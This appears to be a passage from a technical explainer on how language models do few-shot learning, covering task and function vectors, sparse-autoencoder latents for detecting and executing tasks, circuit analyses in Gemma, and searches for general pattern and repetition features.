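If a vector represents a task, arithmetic on vectors might produce new tasks. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item and giving the capital of the first item, then combined them:

$$v^*_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

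The subtraction should remove "take the first item and copy it", leaving "take the last item and give its capital", where the right answer is "Paris". They compared the combined vector with one extracted directly from examples of the new task, and with the examples themselves. Unlike the earlier results, these accuracies for GPT-J include cases that the model got wrong when given examples.

| Task on the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Combined vector |
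|---|---|---|---|
| Give the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Give the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Give the opposite | 25% | 2% | 7% |

The combined vector beat the ten-example prompt on three of the eight tasks tested, including capitals. For those tasks, choosing an item and transforming it seem to be partly separable, which is hard to reconcile with one indivisible direction per task. Combining worked badly for opposites and translation, so this doesn't extend to every task. When a vector outperforms the prompt, it produces behaviour that the prompt did not, so a vector's ability to produce a behaviour is an imperfect guide to what happens during ordinary few-shot learning.

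### What newer models changed

Most of the models in the 2023 experiments are old and small by current standards. Kharlapenko and colleagues reproduced the basic effect in Google's Gemma 1 2B, using states averaged over the arrows in the prompts. Their vectors worked best in the middle layers, although the researchers measured how much the probability of the right answers increased, not how often the model gave them.

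The broadest replication, *Steering off Course* (2025), tested task vectors and function vectors in 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, from families including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. How well the vectors worked depended heavily on the model, the task and the method. The ten heads used for GPT-J were not a good choice in general, because changing the number of heads had different effects in other models and tasks. The scores were the best over several settings, so if anything they overstate how well the vectors work.

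Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 12 tasks on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, each with and without instruction tuning. He called his vectors function vectors, but he computed them by subtracting states and did not select any heads:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{few-shot}}] - \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{zero-shot}}]$$

The subtraction removes the effect of the shared layout and final token, which a plain average keeps. Across the six models, accuracy ranged from 84.5% to 100% on plurals and from 82.3% to 98.2% on the past tense. But accuracy on naming a word's broader category was 8.5% in the base Llama model and 90.2% in the base Gemma model. Capitalising words worked reasonably well in Llama and Gemma but almost never in Mistral.

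These figures are not comparable with the 2023 ones because Nadaf's prompts name the task, as in "The opposite of fast is", which makes it fairly clear even without examples. He also reported accuracy at the best layer and strength for each case, and the work is a single-author preprint. The vectors worked best on tasks the model already did well without examples (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87), and he concluded that they redirect existing abilities rather than teach new ones. The best layers, 2 to 8, were also much earlier than the ones Hendel and colleagues used. Perhaps a vector needs to supply less information when the prompt already names the task, and mainly pushes the model to answer immediately in one word.

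*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a harder task, for which a 7-billion-weight Qwen model was adapted to track which of eight states a sequence is in. Function vectors from demonstration prompts transferred poorly to the model's normal sequences, so the heads' outputs had to be averaged over those sequences instead.

The newer work supports the existence of the effect but makes it look much less uniform. It's reasonable to expect that a simple, familiar task will have a working vector in a current open model, but not that a given method, layer or number of heads will find it.

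### What a working vector does and doesn't establish

If a vector passes the zero-shot test on many unseen words, then a single position's activations can hold information about the task, separately from the word to be transformed, and later layers can use that information. The model therefore doesn't have to consult the examples afresh for each answer in these tasks. The conflicting-task experiment shows that, in at least some models, later layers do rely on this information even when the examples are available. These results still leave several possibilities for what the vector is.

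A function vector might only summarise likely answers. When Todd and colleagues applied GPT-J's output step directly to the function vector for capitals, the top words were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". Such a vector could help just by making capital cities more probable, while the model's own association between Poland and Warsaw selects the right one. To test this, they built new vectors that favoured the same top 100 words but were otherwise free to differ.

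For capitals, the constructed vector reached 58.1% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the original, so likely answers may account for much of the effect. For antonyms, it reached only 4.8%, compared with 48.2%. The original antonym vector's top words were "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which seem more related to reversal than to particular answers. Matching the scores of all 50,000 words in the vocabulary raised antonym accuracy to 39.6%, but this is weak evidence either way. Those 50,000 scores almost completely determine the vector's 4,096 numbers, so the constructed vector may be nearly identical to the original.

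Hendel and colleagues found words such as "English" and "translate" in LLaMA 13B's vector for translating French. These words seem to describe the task, although neither appeared in the prompt. In Pythia 12B, the same procedure gave mostly fragments and common words such as "in" and "and", yet the vectors still worked. Nadaf likewise found vectors with over 90% accuracy whose top words made no sense. Because the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, unreadable words don't prove that a vector lacks information about the answers, but they make it hard to argue that every working vector is just a list of answers.

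Alternatively, a task vector might be a linear combination of the demonstrations that precede it, as *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures. If so, inserting the vector would be closer to giving the model one averaged example than to giving it a rule, and the model might still have to infer the rule from that example.

Accuracy can't distinguish between these possibilities because it measures only the top answer. Two interventions could both make "slow" the top answer, while only one makes "quick" nearly as likely. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes judging vectors by the whole next-token distribution they produce. A vector that reproduced the few-shot distribution would be a more convincing substitute for the examples, but it still might not be a single feature.

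The antonym vector would count as a single pattern feature only if it kept its effect when reduced to one direction within it. Neither of the 2023 methods tests this. A copied state includes everything the model has at that position, and a function vector sums the outputs of at least ten heads, which may each contribute something different. The composition results suggest a mixture, at least for tasks with separable parts. Splitting the vectors into SAE latents, as Kharlapenko and colleagues did, is a more direct test.

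## Which individual features do sparse autoencoders find in few-shot prompts?

Kharlapenko and colleagues broke task vectors down into SAE latents. Their main model was Gemma 1 2B, which has 18 layers. For each layer, they trained an SAE on the residual stream, another on the attention output, and a *transcoder*, which resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input. Their 23 tasks included antonyms, capitals, verb forms, translation and picking an item from a list. The two kinds of latent that mattered were *task-execution features*, which activate just before an answer is due, and *task-detection features*, which activate on the answers in completed examples.

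### Why a task vector needs cleaning

The obvious first step is to pass the task vector through the SAE's encoder and see which latents activate. In Gemma 1 2B, more than ten did on average, and most were irrelevant to the task. The vector that the decoder rebuilt from them also improved the model's answers noticeably less than the original did. In the group's first experiments, on Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini in 2024, a single vector activated around 100 latents, many of which were active on almost any text or on repeated patterns in general. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) also reports latents that recur across different in-context tasks, so some of the seemingly irrelevant latents may be related to patterns.

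Part of the trouble is that a task vector is an average over many arrows, whereas an SAE learns to rebuild single activations. The invented SAE with three latents from the first section shows what can go wrong. It rebuilds (2, 0) and (0, 2) perfectly. Their average is (1, 1), for which the encoder computes

$$f_1 = \text{ReLU}(1-1) = 0, \qquad f_2 = \text{ReLU}(1-1) = 0, \qquad f_3 = \text{ReLU}(1+1-2) = 0$$

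No latent is active, and the SAE rebuilds the average as (0, 0). Encoding each activation first and then averaging the strengths avoids this, since it gives $f_1 = f_2 = 1$ and so the right vector. But the list then includes every latent that was active on either activation. Over many prompts it would grow long, because it would include latents for particular words and for the layout. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried both orders and found that they worked about equally well as a starting point.

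They also tried an existing algorithm that ignores the encoder and searches for a small set of latents whose directions add up to approximately the vector. It couldn't preserve the vector's effect with only a few latents. Approximating the whole vector is probably the wrong goal, because a large part of it may be irrelevant to the task while a small part is essential.

### Keeping the latents that help

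*Task vector cleaning* therefore chooses latents by their effect on the model's answers. For antonyms, it works like this:

1. Encode the task vector with the SAE, and use the strengths of the latents as starting weights $\theta$.
2. Add up the latents' directions in proportion to these weights, which gives a new vector $v_\theta$.
3. Add $v_\theta$ to the residual stream at the arrow in 24 zero-shot prompts such as "fast →", and record the probability that the model gives to each right answer.
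4. Adjust $\theta$ to reduce the loss below, then go back to step 2. Stop when the number of active latents has stayed the same for 50 rounds.

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) + \lambda \,\|\theta\|_1$$

The first term is the prediction loss, which is the negative log probability of the right answer, averaged over the prompts. The second is a constant $\lambda$ times the *L1 norm* of the weights, which is the sum of their absolute values. A latent keeps a nonzero weight only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than its weight adds to the second term.

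Suppose that the encoder finds three latents in the antonym vector, one for opposites, one for the arrow layout and one for short words. With invented losses and $\lambda = 0.02$, the algorithm might pass through these stages:

| Weights (opposites, layout, short words) | Prediction loss | L1 penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 3 | 2.10 | 0.20 | 2.30 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 2.15 | 0.06 | 2.21 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 1.70 | 0.12 | 1.82 |

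Dropping the layout and short-word latents barely worsens prediction and removes most of the penalty. Doubling the remaining weight then raises the probability of the right answer from about 12% to 18%, so a cleaned vector can be more effective than the original.

Cleaning the task vectors removed 50–80% of their active latents across Gemma 1 2B, two Gemma 2 models and Phi-3, while preserving the vectors' effect on the loss. In Gemma 1 2B, the cleaned vectors matched the originals up to layer 14. In the group's early experiments, cleaning left between 5 and 15 latents for most tasks at layer 12, where the task vectors worked well.

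### Latents that activate before the answer

Among the remaining latents, Kharlapenko and colleagues found task-execution features, which also activate on examples of the task in ordinary web text, most strongly on the token just before the task is complete. The antonym feature activates on phrases such as "tropical and temperate" and "local and remote". In "hot and cold", it would activate most strongly on "and", before the model has processed "cold". A feature for translating into English activates on "la ciudad dorada" (the golden city) and "joie de vivre" (joy of life), and another activates before a person's occupation.

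These latents activate both on an arrow in a few-shot prompt and on "and" in a sentence about the climate, which is good evidence that they represent more than the prompt's layout. The SAE learned them from web text, and the cleaning changed only the weights in the sum, so the procedure didn't force the latents to activate on opposites in prose. However, the examples come from the strongest activations, and weaker ones may fit the pattern less clearly.

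To test each latent's effect, the researchers added one latent at a time at the arrow in a zero-shot prompt. They used a strength of 15 for every latent, chosen in trial runs, and measured the change in loss over 32 word pairs for each task. Most latents that strongly affected one task had little effect on unrelated tasks. Only a few latents in each task vector helped much on their own.

The chart of these results looks cleaner than the raw data because the researchers rescaled the values within each task, set small ones to zero and left out latents with little effect on any task. They also treated any increase in loss as no change, so "little effect on unrelated tasks" means little benefit. In their early experiments, steering with the latent for the wrong task could increase the loss several times over. This doesn't necessarily count against the proposal, since a latent that pushes the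 model towards opposites should make it worse at plurals.

The translation tasks shared latents, including one for "English into a foreign language" that helped with Italian, French and Spanish, so something else in the vector had to specify the language. In early experiments, the researchers also found latents for foreign text alongside it, which they thought encode the target language. A rule such as "translate into Spanish" may therefore be a combination of two broader latents rather than a latent of its own, much like the combination of opposites and letter counts imagined earlier.

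The basic result also held in Gemma 2 2B, although no single strength suited every latent. The researchers tried strengths from 30 to 300 and chose the best one for each latent.

On the tests set out earlier, single execution features do well when researchers add them to a bare word but less well when they subtract them from a full prompt. For the subtraction test, the researchers used prompts with 32 examples and subtracted each latent at every arrow, at a strength that reduced accuracy by at least ten percentage points on some task. Some execution features damaged mainly their own task, but overall the effects were much less specific than those of adding latents, and latents with no connection to any one task also did substantial damage.

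### Searching the rest of the model

A task vector comes from one layer and one kind of token, so decomposing it can't show how the model built it. To find the earlier steps, Kharlapenko and colleagues adapted *sparse feature circuits*, a method that searches for a set of latents and connections between them that account for a behaviour. Researchers had previously used the method on models about thirty times smaller.

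The search needs an estimate of how much each latent affects the prediction. Removing every latent in turn would take too many runs, so the researchers estimated all the effects at once from gradients. If $m$ measures how well the model predicts the answers and $f_i$ is the strength of latent $i$, then the contribution of that latent is roughly

$$\text{effect}_i \approx f_i \, \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

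This estimate would be exact if $m$ changed linearly as the latent went from its current strength to zero, but neural networks rarely behave that way. When the researchers compared the estimates with the measured effects of removing latents, the two agreed poorly in the first few layers. For attention outputs and transcoders, the estimates became adequate only in the last third of the model.

The researchers also made two changes to the method for few-shot prompts. First, they grouped the tokens by role (input, arrow, output, line break and so on) and added up each latent's effects within a group, rather than treating every position separately. Each node of the circuit is therefore a latent paired with a role, such as "latent 11618 on arrows". Second, they scored the model's predictions for every example except the first. When they scored only the final answer, latents that seemed relevant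 to the task often appeared to do harm elsewhere in the prompt. One explanation they gave is that copying circuits matter much more for the last pair.

To judge the circuits they found, they used a measure called *faithfulness*:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the score of the whole model, $m(C)$ is the score when only the nodes in circuit $C$ are active, and $m(\emptyset)$ is the score when no nodes are active. If the whole model scores −1, the circuit −3 and the empty circuit −6, the circuit's faithfulness is 3/5, or 0.6.

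The researchers achieved roughly that with 500 nodes, averaged over tasks. Within layers 11 and 12 alone, they needed only around 10 to 60. The reverse test, removing the top nodes, was less favourable. Removing a few dozen damaged performance in the smaller models of the original work, but similar damage here required removing several hundred. The model evidently has many partly interchangeable ways of reaching its answer, and the researchers report often seeing several competing features for one task. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the proposal, in which a single latent represents the pattern and the model's performance depends entirely on it.

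The circuits were at least specific to their tasks. The researchers removed the most important nodes for one task until its faithfulness fell to 0.3, then tested the other tasks. The damage was largely limited to the target task and closely related ones, such as different translation tasks, or naming a person's language and naming a place's language. Groups of nodes therefore passed a removal test that single latents mostly failed.

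The search covered only layers 10 to 17 of the model's 18. The researchers left out the earlier layers because the estimates were poor there and because those layers mostly process individual tokens. The 500-node circuit therefore covers only the later layers and leaves out how the model first works out that "hot" and "cold" are opposites.

### Latents that activate on completed examples

The task-detection features, a group of latents near the top of these circuits, activate one step earlier, on the answers in the examples. In web text, the antonym feature activates on the second half of a contrast, such as "Long Term Target" after "Short Term Target", or "min temp" after "max temp". A latent for "-ing" forms activates on "by sending", and one for countries activates on "Bulgaria's president".

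Kharlapenko and colleagues added up how strongly each kind of latent activated on each type of token, and averaged the shares over all tasks:

| Token | Task-execution features | Task-detection features |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89.80% | 0.0% |
| Output (the answer) | 6.46% | 96.76% |
| Input | 3.2% | 3.22% |
| Line break | 0.54% | 0.01% |

The striking difference in where execution and detection features are active is partly due to how the researchers selected them. They extracted execution features from vectors averaged over arrows and detection features from vectors averaged over outputs, so each kind was bound to be active at the position where they looked for it. But the method didn't guarantee that the features would show so little activity at other positions.

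Detection features activate on completed examples, and a bare word provides none. For the steering test, the researchers therefore put a dummy pair, "X → Y", before the new word and added the latent at "Y". On the antonym prompt, the model would then behave as though "Y" had been the opposite of "X". Steering worked best at layers 10 and 11, just before the layer where they had found the execution features. Again, most latents helped one task or a few similar ones.

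The paper's most important claim is that the detection and execution features are connected, and the researchers tested it on ordinary prompts with real examples. For each task, they took the detection and execution features with the strongest steering effects. They removed the detection feature's direction at layer 11 and measured how much the execution features' activity fell. They held the attention patterns fixed, so each head's weight on each position stayed the same and any change had to come from what the head read at those positions.

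Removing a detection feature substantially reduced the activity of the matching execution feature. For translation, features from different tasks strongly affected one another, which suggests that the tasks share mechanisms. The circuits connect the two kinds of feature through attention outputs and MLPs. On the antonym prompt, a detection feature would activate on "cold" and "small", attention heads would carry its effect to the last arrow, and the antonym execution feature would activate there before the model outputs "slow".

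The link was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning verbs into "-ing" forms. The researchers left this for further investigation. The link for professions may be weak because the strongest detection feature activates on "journalist" and related words, so it contributes little when the examples are about singers and physicists. The researchers say that for some tasks detection was split among several latents for individual words, and they attribute this to the limited capacity of their SAEs. If so, the model may still detect that the answers are professions, even though no single latent in the dictionary captures this. The "-ing" task is harder to explain this way because its detection feature looks quite general.

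### Did the cleaning create the effect?

Cleaning adjusts the weights until the model gives the right answers, so it is somewhat circular to treat a low loss on those answers as a sign that the cleaned vector represents the task. With enough latents to choose from, an optimiser might find a combination that makes the model produce opposites through a mechanism that few-shot prompts never use.

In the group's early experiments, vectors averaged over output tokens usually had no useful effect at "Y" until the researchers cleaned them. Cleaning may have removed clutter that masked a real signal, or the optimisation may have created an effect that wasn't there before. The researchers' tests on 24 further word pairs show that a cleaned vector doesn't just encode particular answers, but a vector that works through a route the model never normally uses could generalise to new words just as well.

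The researchers recognised the problem early and rated the method's faithfulness to the original vector as low. They defended the method by noting that the SAE restricts the optimiser to between 10 and 100 directions, and that the penalty keeps few of them active. Starting from random weights also failed, so the original task vector must contribute something that the optimiser can't easily find without it.

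A further experiment on Phi-3 supports them. The researchers cleaned a task vector from layer 4, where the latents are hard to interpret, then inserted it early in the model and examined which latents became active in later layers. Of the 25 most active latents at layer 18, 15 were the same as in an ordinary task vector from that layer, and those related to the task were relatively stronger. The cleaned vector therefore seems to trigger much the same processing as the examples do.

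They proposed a more direct check: picking interpretable latents by hand, tuning only their weights and seeing whether the resulting vector still works. The later steering experiments with single latents come close to this. Each used one direction at a fixed strength, so the optimiser had no combination to exploit, and several of the latents still worked. The remaining weakness is that the cleaning still determined which latents the researchers tried.

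Ordinary few-shot prompts provide evidence that doesn't depend on the cleaned weights. The execution features are active on the arrows without steering, and they weaken when the researchers remove the detection features. This makes it hard to dismiss the latents as products of the optimiser. But the ablation measured the activity of other latents, not whether the model still wrote "slow". The evidence that the features affect answers comes from steering bare words, from the less specific subtraction tests, and from removing whole groups of nodes. It would be more convincing to remove only the antonym execution feature and find that the model could still form plurals but no longer opposites.

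### A rule or a kind of answer?

Even a feature that drives the answer may represent less than its label suggests. The researchers noted in their early work that the detection feature for "country to capital" activates on the names of capitals in texts that mention no country. They concluded that such features may represent something like "predict the most appropriate capital in this context".

The feature for turning verbs into the past tense has the same problem. In ordinary text, it activates most strongly before any verb that should be in the past tense, whether or not the present tense has appeared, so "past tense next" would be a better label than "present to past". Another possible explanation, according to the researchers, is that their text collection may contain few pairs such as "walk" and "walked" for the feature to activate on. Another early observation was that the occupation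 latent improved performance on several tasks that map a person to one of their properties, so its label may be too narrow.

Invented prompts could test whether the past-tense feature represents the rule (change the input to its past tense) or only the kind of answer (a past-tense verb). In "walk → jumped, sing → slept, cook →", every answer is in the past tense, but none is the past tense of its input. A latent for the rule should be much less active on the last arrow here than after "walk → walked, sing → sang", while a latent for the kind of answer should hardly change.

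Even if many execution features specify only a kind of answer, they would still be useful to the model. In Todd and colleagues' control experiment, pushing the model towards likely answers achieved much of the effect for capitals but little of it for antonyms.

Antonyms are again the better case for the proposal, because a word is an opposite only in relation to another word, as "slow" is to "fast". A latent that activates on "and" before "temperate" has to depend on "tropical" earlier in the sentence, or at least on signs that a contrast is coming. It could therefore be a known-rule feature, whereas "past tense next" is only part of a rule.

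None of these findings cover rules that are new to the model. Kharlapenko and colleagues say that separate detection and execution features make sense only if the model is classifying the task rather than learning it. They found clearer features for some tasks than for others, but didn't examine whether the tasks with clearer features are common in training text.

### How far can anyone trust a latent's label?

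The steering and ablation experiments address only some of the general reasons to be careful about labels such as "antonyms" and "translation into English".

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on versions of the same models with randomized weights. They automatically labelled and scored 100 latents from each SAE. In many settings, especially in larger models, the scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained ones, so a network that has learned nothing can evidently yield latents that are easy to label.

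Latents in the random networks tended to activate on one or a few specific tokens at every depth, whereas latents in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. By this standard, the antonym execution feature doesn't look like a product of randomness, because it activates on different tokens and depends on a contrast in the surrounding text. The "journalist" latent looks much more like a latent from a random network.

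Steering provides stronger evidence against this objection. A random network cannot produce opposites, so no latent in it could improve its answers to "fast →" the way the execution features improve Gemma's. This settles the objection for latents with a clear and specific effect, but not for the others in the dictionary.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds a related problem in trained models. It compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose decoder directions are random and fixed during training. The fixed versions still had high interpretability scores, and when the directions could move slightly from their random starting points, the scores matched those of ordinary SAEs. So a good label doesn't show that the SAE has found a direction the model uses. The steering results don't fully settle whether it has, since cleaning might also find a useful sum of random directions. A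 good control would be to run the whole procedure on an SAE with fixed random directions. If the learned directions matter, single latents from that SAE should do much worse than the antonym feature.

A feature may also correlate with a property of the task without affecting the model's output. *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes transformers trained on modular arithmetic, in which three to five latents out of several hundred closely tracked properties of the task, such as how many numbers the model had to add. Setting them to zero barely changed the model's accuracy. In Gemma, removing detection features did change what happened later in the model, so those features have a causal effect there.

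Steering can also be unreliable. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and confirmed that many latents, but not all, activate and steer as their labels suggest. A latent in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" also activated on "coffin", and turning it down strongly made the model write about lowering a "casket" at a funeral. The latent apparently represents the letters "coff". Turning up a tennis latent by a coefficient of 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and a coefficient of 2 changed it to tennis. With a latent for coffee and health, a coefficient of 5 produced coffee, 6 produced tea, and at 8 the grammar began to break down.

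They chose these cases as illustrations, so the results don't show how common such failures are. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured the effect on many word pairs and all their tasks, so their conclusion doesn't rest on a few striking outputs. But the experiments on Gemma show similar sensitivity, since Gemma 2 and the subtraction test in Gemma 1 both needed a separate strength for each latent. The ablations are more informative about how much a direction contributes at its natural strength.

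It's also possible to compare SAEs with features that researchers build from labelled data. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did so with GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". For each property of a sentence, such as which name is the right answer, they averaged the activations over all sentences that share a value of the property and subtracted the overall average:

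$$u_v = \text{mean}(a \mid \text{property} = v) - \text{mean}(a)$$

Replacing one such feature with another changed the model's prediction as intended more than 80% of the time. SAEs trained on these sentences could edit the order of the names, and to a small extent the names themselves, but needed to change more latents. SAEs trained on general web text often needed to change 32 or more latents for a noticeable effect, and did about as well as SAEs with random, fixed directions trained on the task sentences. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, a later paper, disputes the gap between SAEs and supervised features. It describes the first evaluation as mostly exploratory and notes that the different types of SAE had not been optimized for performance.

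A task vector is a supervised feature, because researchers make it by averaging activations from prompts they know share a task. When a cleaned vector with a handful of SAE latents matches or beats the original, the latents therefore do at least as well as a supervised feature, even though the SAE was trained on general web text. However, the cleaning used the right answers as a guide. Without them, the encoder alone produced a cluttered, weaker vector, which is why cleaning was necessary.

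Makelov and colleagues also found that when an activation carries two properties that both affect the answer, an SAE tends to learn latents for the one with the larger magnitude and miss the other. They called this *feature occlusion*. At an arrow, the layout of the prompt might well have a larger magnitude than the task, so a dictionary could lack a latent for a pattern that the model represents. Steering can't reveal such a feature, because researchers can steer only with the latents in the dictionary.

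## Is there a feature for "a pattern is under way", whatever the pattern?

Most of the execution and detection features in Gemma are specific to one task or a few similar ones. A general pattern signal, the weakest version of the proposal, would be active on any consistent series of examples, whether of antonyms, past tenses or something else. Several groups have found latents or neurons that might fit this description, mostly while studying other questions.

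### Labels that mention patterns

The "repeated pattern" latents that cluttered the Phi-3 task vectors are one candidate for a general pattern feature, but Kharlapenko and colleagues reported no separate test of them. The description could equally refer to repeated words, or to the arrows and commas that recur in every few-shot prompt. Cleaning the vectors also kept a few of the latents that are nearly always active, and removing those made the vectors noticeably less effective. A task vector may therefore need some general component as well as the latents for its task.

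Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE latents, lists one in GPT-2 Small with the automatic label "patterns or sequences of words". This latent probably responds to writing about patterns, as in an article on knitting, rather than to a pattern under way. The words that its direction promotes most are "pattern", "patterns" and "Pattern", and a second automatic label, from another model, is "references to patterns and pattern recognition". The latent is also active on only 0.032% of tokens, or about one in 3,000, which seems too rare for a signal that should respond to every list, table and refrain. An easy check is whether it is active on "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", where the word "pattern" never appears.

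### Latents shared by four tasks

It's more informative to start from prompts that follow patterns and look for latents that they share. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* describes such a search in Gemma 2 2B, with SAEs of about 65,000 latents on the residual stream after layer 12. The four tasks were:

- **Copying:** a sequence of random words reappears, and the model has to give the word that followed it the first time.
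- **Word labels:** the model labels a string of random words according to which trigger words it contains.
- **Rule completion:** the model applies rules about made-up categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin".
- **Translation:** the model translates a word after several translated examples.

For each task, the researchers collected 50,000 prompts that the model completed correctly, grouped into 1,000 families of 50 prompts that shared a template or a set of examples. They selected a latent if it was active on the final token of at least 90% of all the prompts and if, in at least 90% of the families, it was active on at least 90% of the family's prompts. This rule excludes latents for particular words, since the words change from family to family.

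They then removed all of a task's selected latents at once at the final token and measured how many prompts the model still got right. They repeated this with three types of SAE. The ReLU type is the basic design from the first section, the TopK type allows only a fixed number of latents to be active, and the Matryoshka type also trains smaller parts of the dictionary to work on their own.

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
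|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 latents, 95.7% | 5 latents, 65.1% | 4 latents, 64.3% |
| Word labels | 25 latents, 76.5% | 9 latents, 18.4% | 14 latents, 19.9% |
| Rule completion | 78 latents, 71.3% | 22 latents, 47.1% | 20 latents, 17.9% |
| Translation | 27 latents, 89.9% | 14 latents, 72.9% | 16 latents, 66.0% |

Removing the same number of other latents, with roughly matched activity, left average accuracy between 92% and 99%, so the selected sets matter to the tasks. The controls can't have been a perfect match, because the rule would have selected any latent that was just as consistently active. They were probably active somewhat less consistently.

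The researchers measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of latents they share by the number of distinct latents in the two sets combined. In the TopK SAE, copying and word labels had an overlap of 0.40, with four of the five copying latents also in the word-label set. In the Matryoshka SAE, word labels had an overlap of 0.36 with translation and 0.31 with rule completion, with eight shared latents in each case. Overlap was lower in the ReLU SAE, at most 0.13.

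Copying random words and translating real ones require very different outputs, so latents used in both are good candidates for a general signal. But a latent that is active on nearly any text would also pass the 90% rule on every task, and the study reports no check that the shared latents are inactive on ordinary prose. Another possibility is that they respond to strange text, since three of the four tasks use random or made-up words. The ablation doesn't show which explanation is right, because it removed each task's whole set of latents rather than only the shared ones.

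The researchers also compared these latents with ones involved in recalling facts. To find latents that could change the country the model gives for a city, they replaced latents' values in a prompt about Paris with their values in a prompt about Tokyo. They found between 2,828 and 12,900 such latents, depending on the SAE, and none was in any of the four in-context sets. Following a pattern and recalling a fact therefore seem to involve different latents, but the selection methods could account for much of this result. If a latent is equally active on both city prompts, swapping its values changes nothing, so the method would not select it. A shared latent could therefore be strongly active on factual prompts and still be missing from the list.

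Finally, they removed latents one at a time and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. Of the 239 latents selected across tasks and SAEs, only six had effects that stayed close to a single direction or a few directions from prompt to prompt. The others had diffuse effects or none that the method could classify. A general signal should behave roughly this way, because a latent that helps the model copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another can't always promote the same word. But so would a latent whose removal merely disturbs the computation.

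### Latents that track useful examples

A model does better with some examples than with others. If it has a general signal that strengthens as the pattern becomes clearer, that signal should be more active when the examples are more useful, whatever the task. In *PULSE*, Hao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that track how useful the examples are, so that they could choose better ones.

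They took 64 questions from a dataset and sampled 32 sets of examples for each. For classification tasks, the usefulness $U$ of a set was the amount by which it increased the right label's lead over its closest rival, compared with a zero-shot prompt. They then compared every pair of sets for the same question, which makes 31,744 pairs. If $\Delta U$ is the difference in usefulness between two sets and $\Delta A_j$ is the difference in how active latent $j$ is, its score is

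$$S_j = \frac{\text{mean}(\Delta U \, \Delta A_j)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(\Delta A_j)}}$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. A positive score means that the latent tends to be more active with the more useful set. In Gemma 2 2B, they kept the 512 highest-scoring and 512 lowest-scoring latents out of 16,384.

These latents do contain information about which examples are useful. When Hao and colleagues used them to choose between ready-made sets of four examples, Gemma averaged 76.3% accuracy on four classification datasets, compared with 69.9% for a random choice. Choosing the examples whose SAE activations were most similar to the question's gave 73.0%.

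However, the latents don't look like a general signal. The top latent for news articles responds to phrases about technology and finance, and the top one for restaurant reviews responds to comments such as praise for the desserts. Any two datasets shared between 87 and 207 of their 1,024 latents, whereas two random selections would share about 64. The largest overlap was between restaurant and laptop reviews, which are similar tasks.

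Even the shared latents often had scores of opposite sign on different datasets. Of the 497 that appeared for exactly two datasets, 44% had a positive score for one and a negative score for the other, close to the 50% expected by chance. Only four latents appeared for all four datasets, and only one of them had a positive score for every dataset. Hao and colleagues conclude that there is no single, task-independent direction for usefulness.

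The evidence about individual latents is also weak. In a second method, Hao and colleagues used the latents only to judge which examples resembled the question. Randomly chosen latents gave 72.1% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for the selected ones. The researchers do not claim that any one latent causes the model to answer better.

PULSE could also have missed a general signal. All the example sets for a question demonstrate the same task with correct answers, so a latent that registers only that a pattern is present might be equally active on all of them, and the subtraction would cancel it. Hao and colleagues also averaged activity over all the tokens in the prompt, which dilutes the signal from any latent that is active only just before the answer. Their results are evidence against a signal that tracks how helpful the examples are, but they provide little evidence about one that is either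 on or off.

### Neurons and latents for repetition

Language models sometimes write the same passage over and over. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, collected 1,000 such texts from each of four models and compared every neuron's average activation in the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average in the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons were much more active afterwards, and those with the largest increases in Gemma 2B grew more active as the repetition went on. Most were in the last layer, with a smaller group in the middle of the model.

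Setting these neurons to zero from the point where the repetition began stopped it in up to 25% of texts, or 35% with the best settings. Turning them up in texts without repetition made the models repeat themselves. In one example, Gemma finished its sentence normally and then started copying text from before the intervention, which suggests that the neurons encourage copying from earlier in the text. Turning up random neurons also caused a lot of repetition, though less, so disrupting a model may cause repetition for reasons unrelated to patterns.

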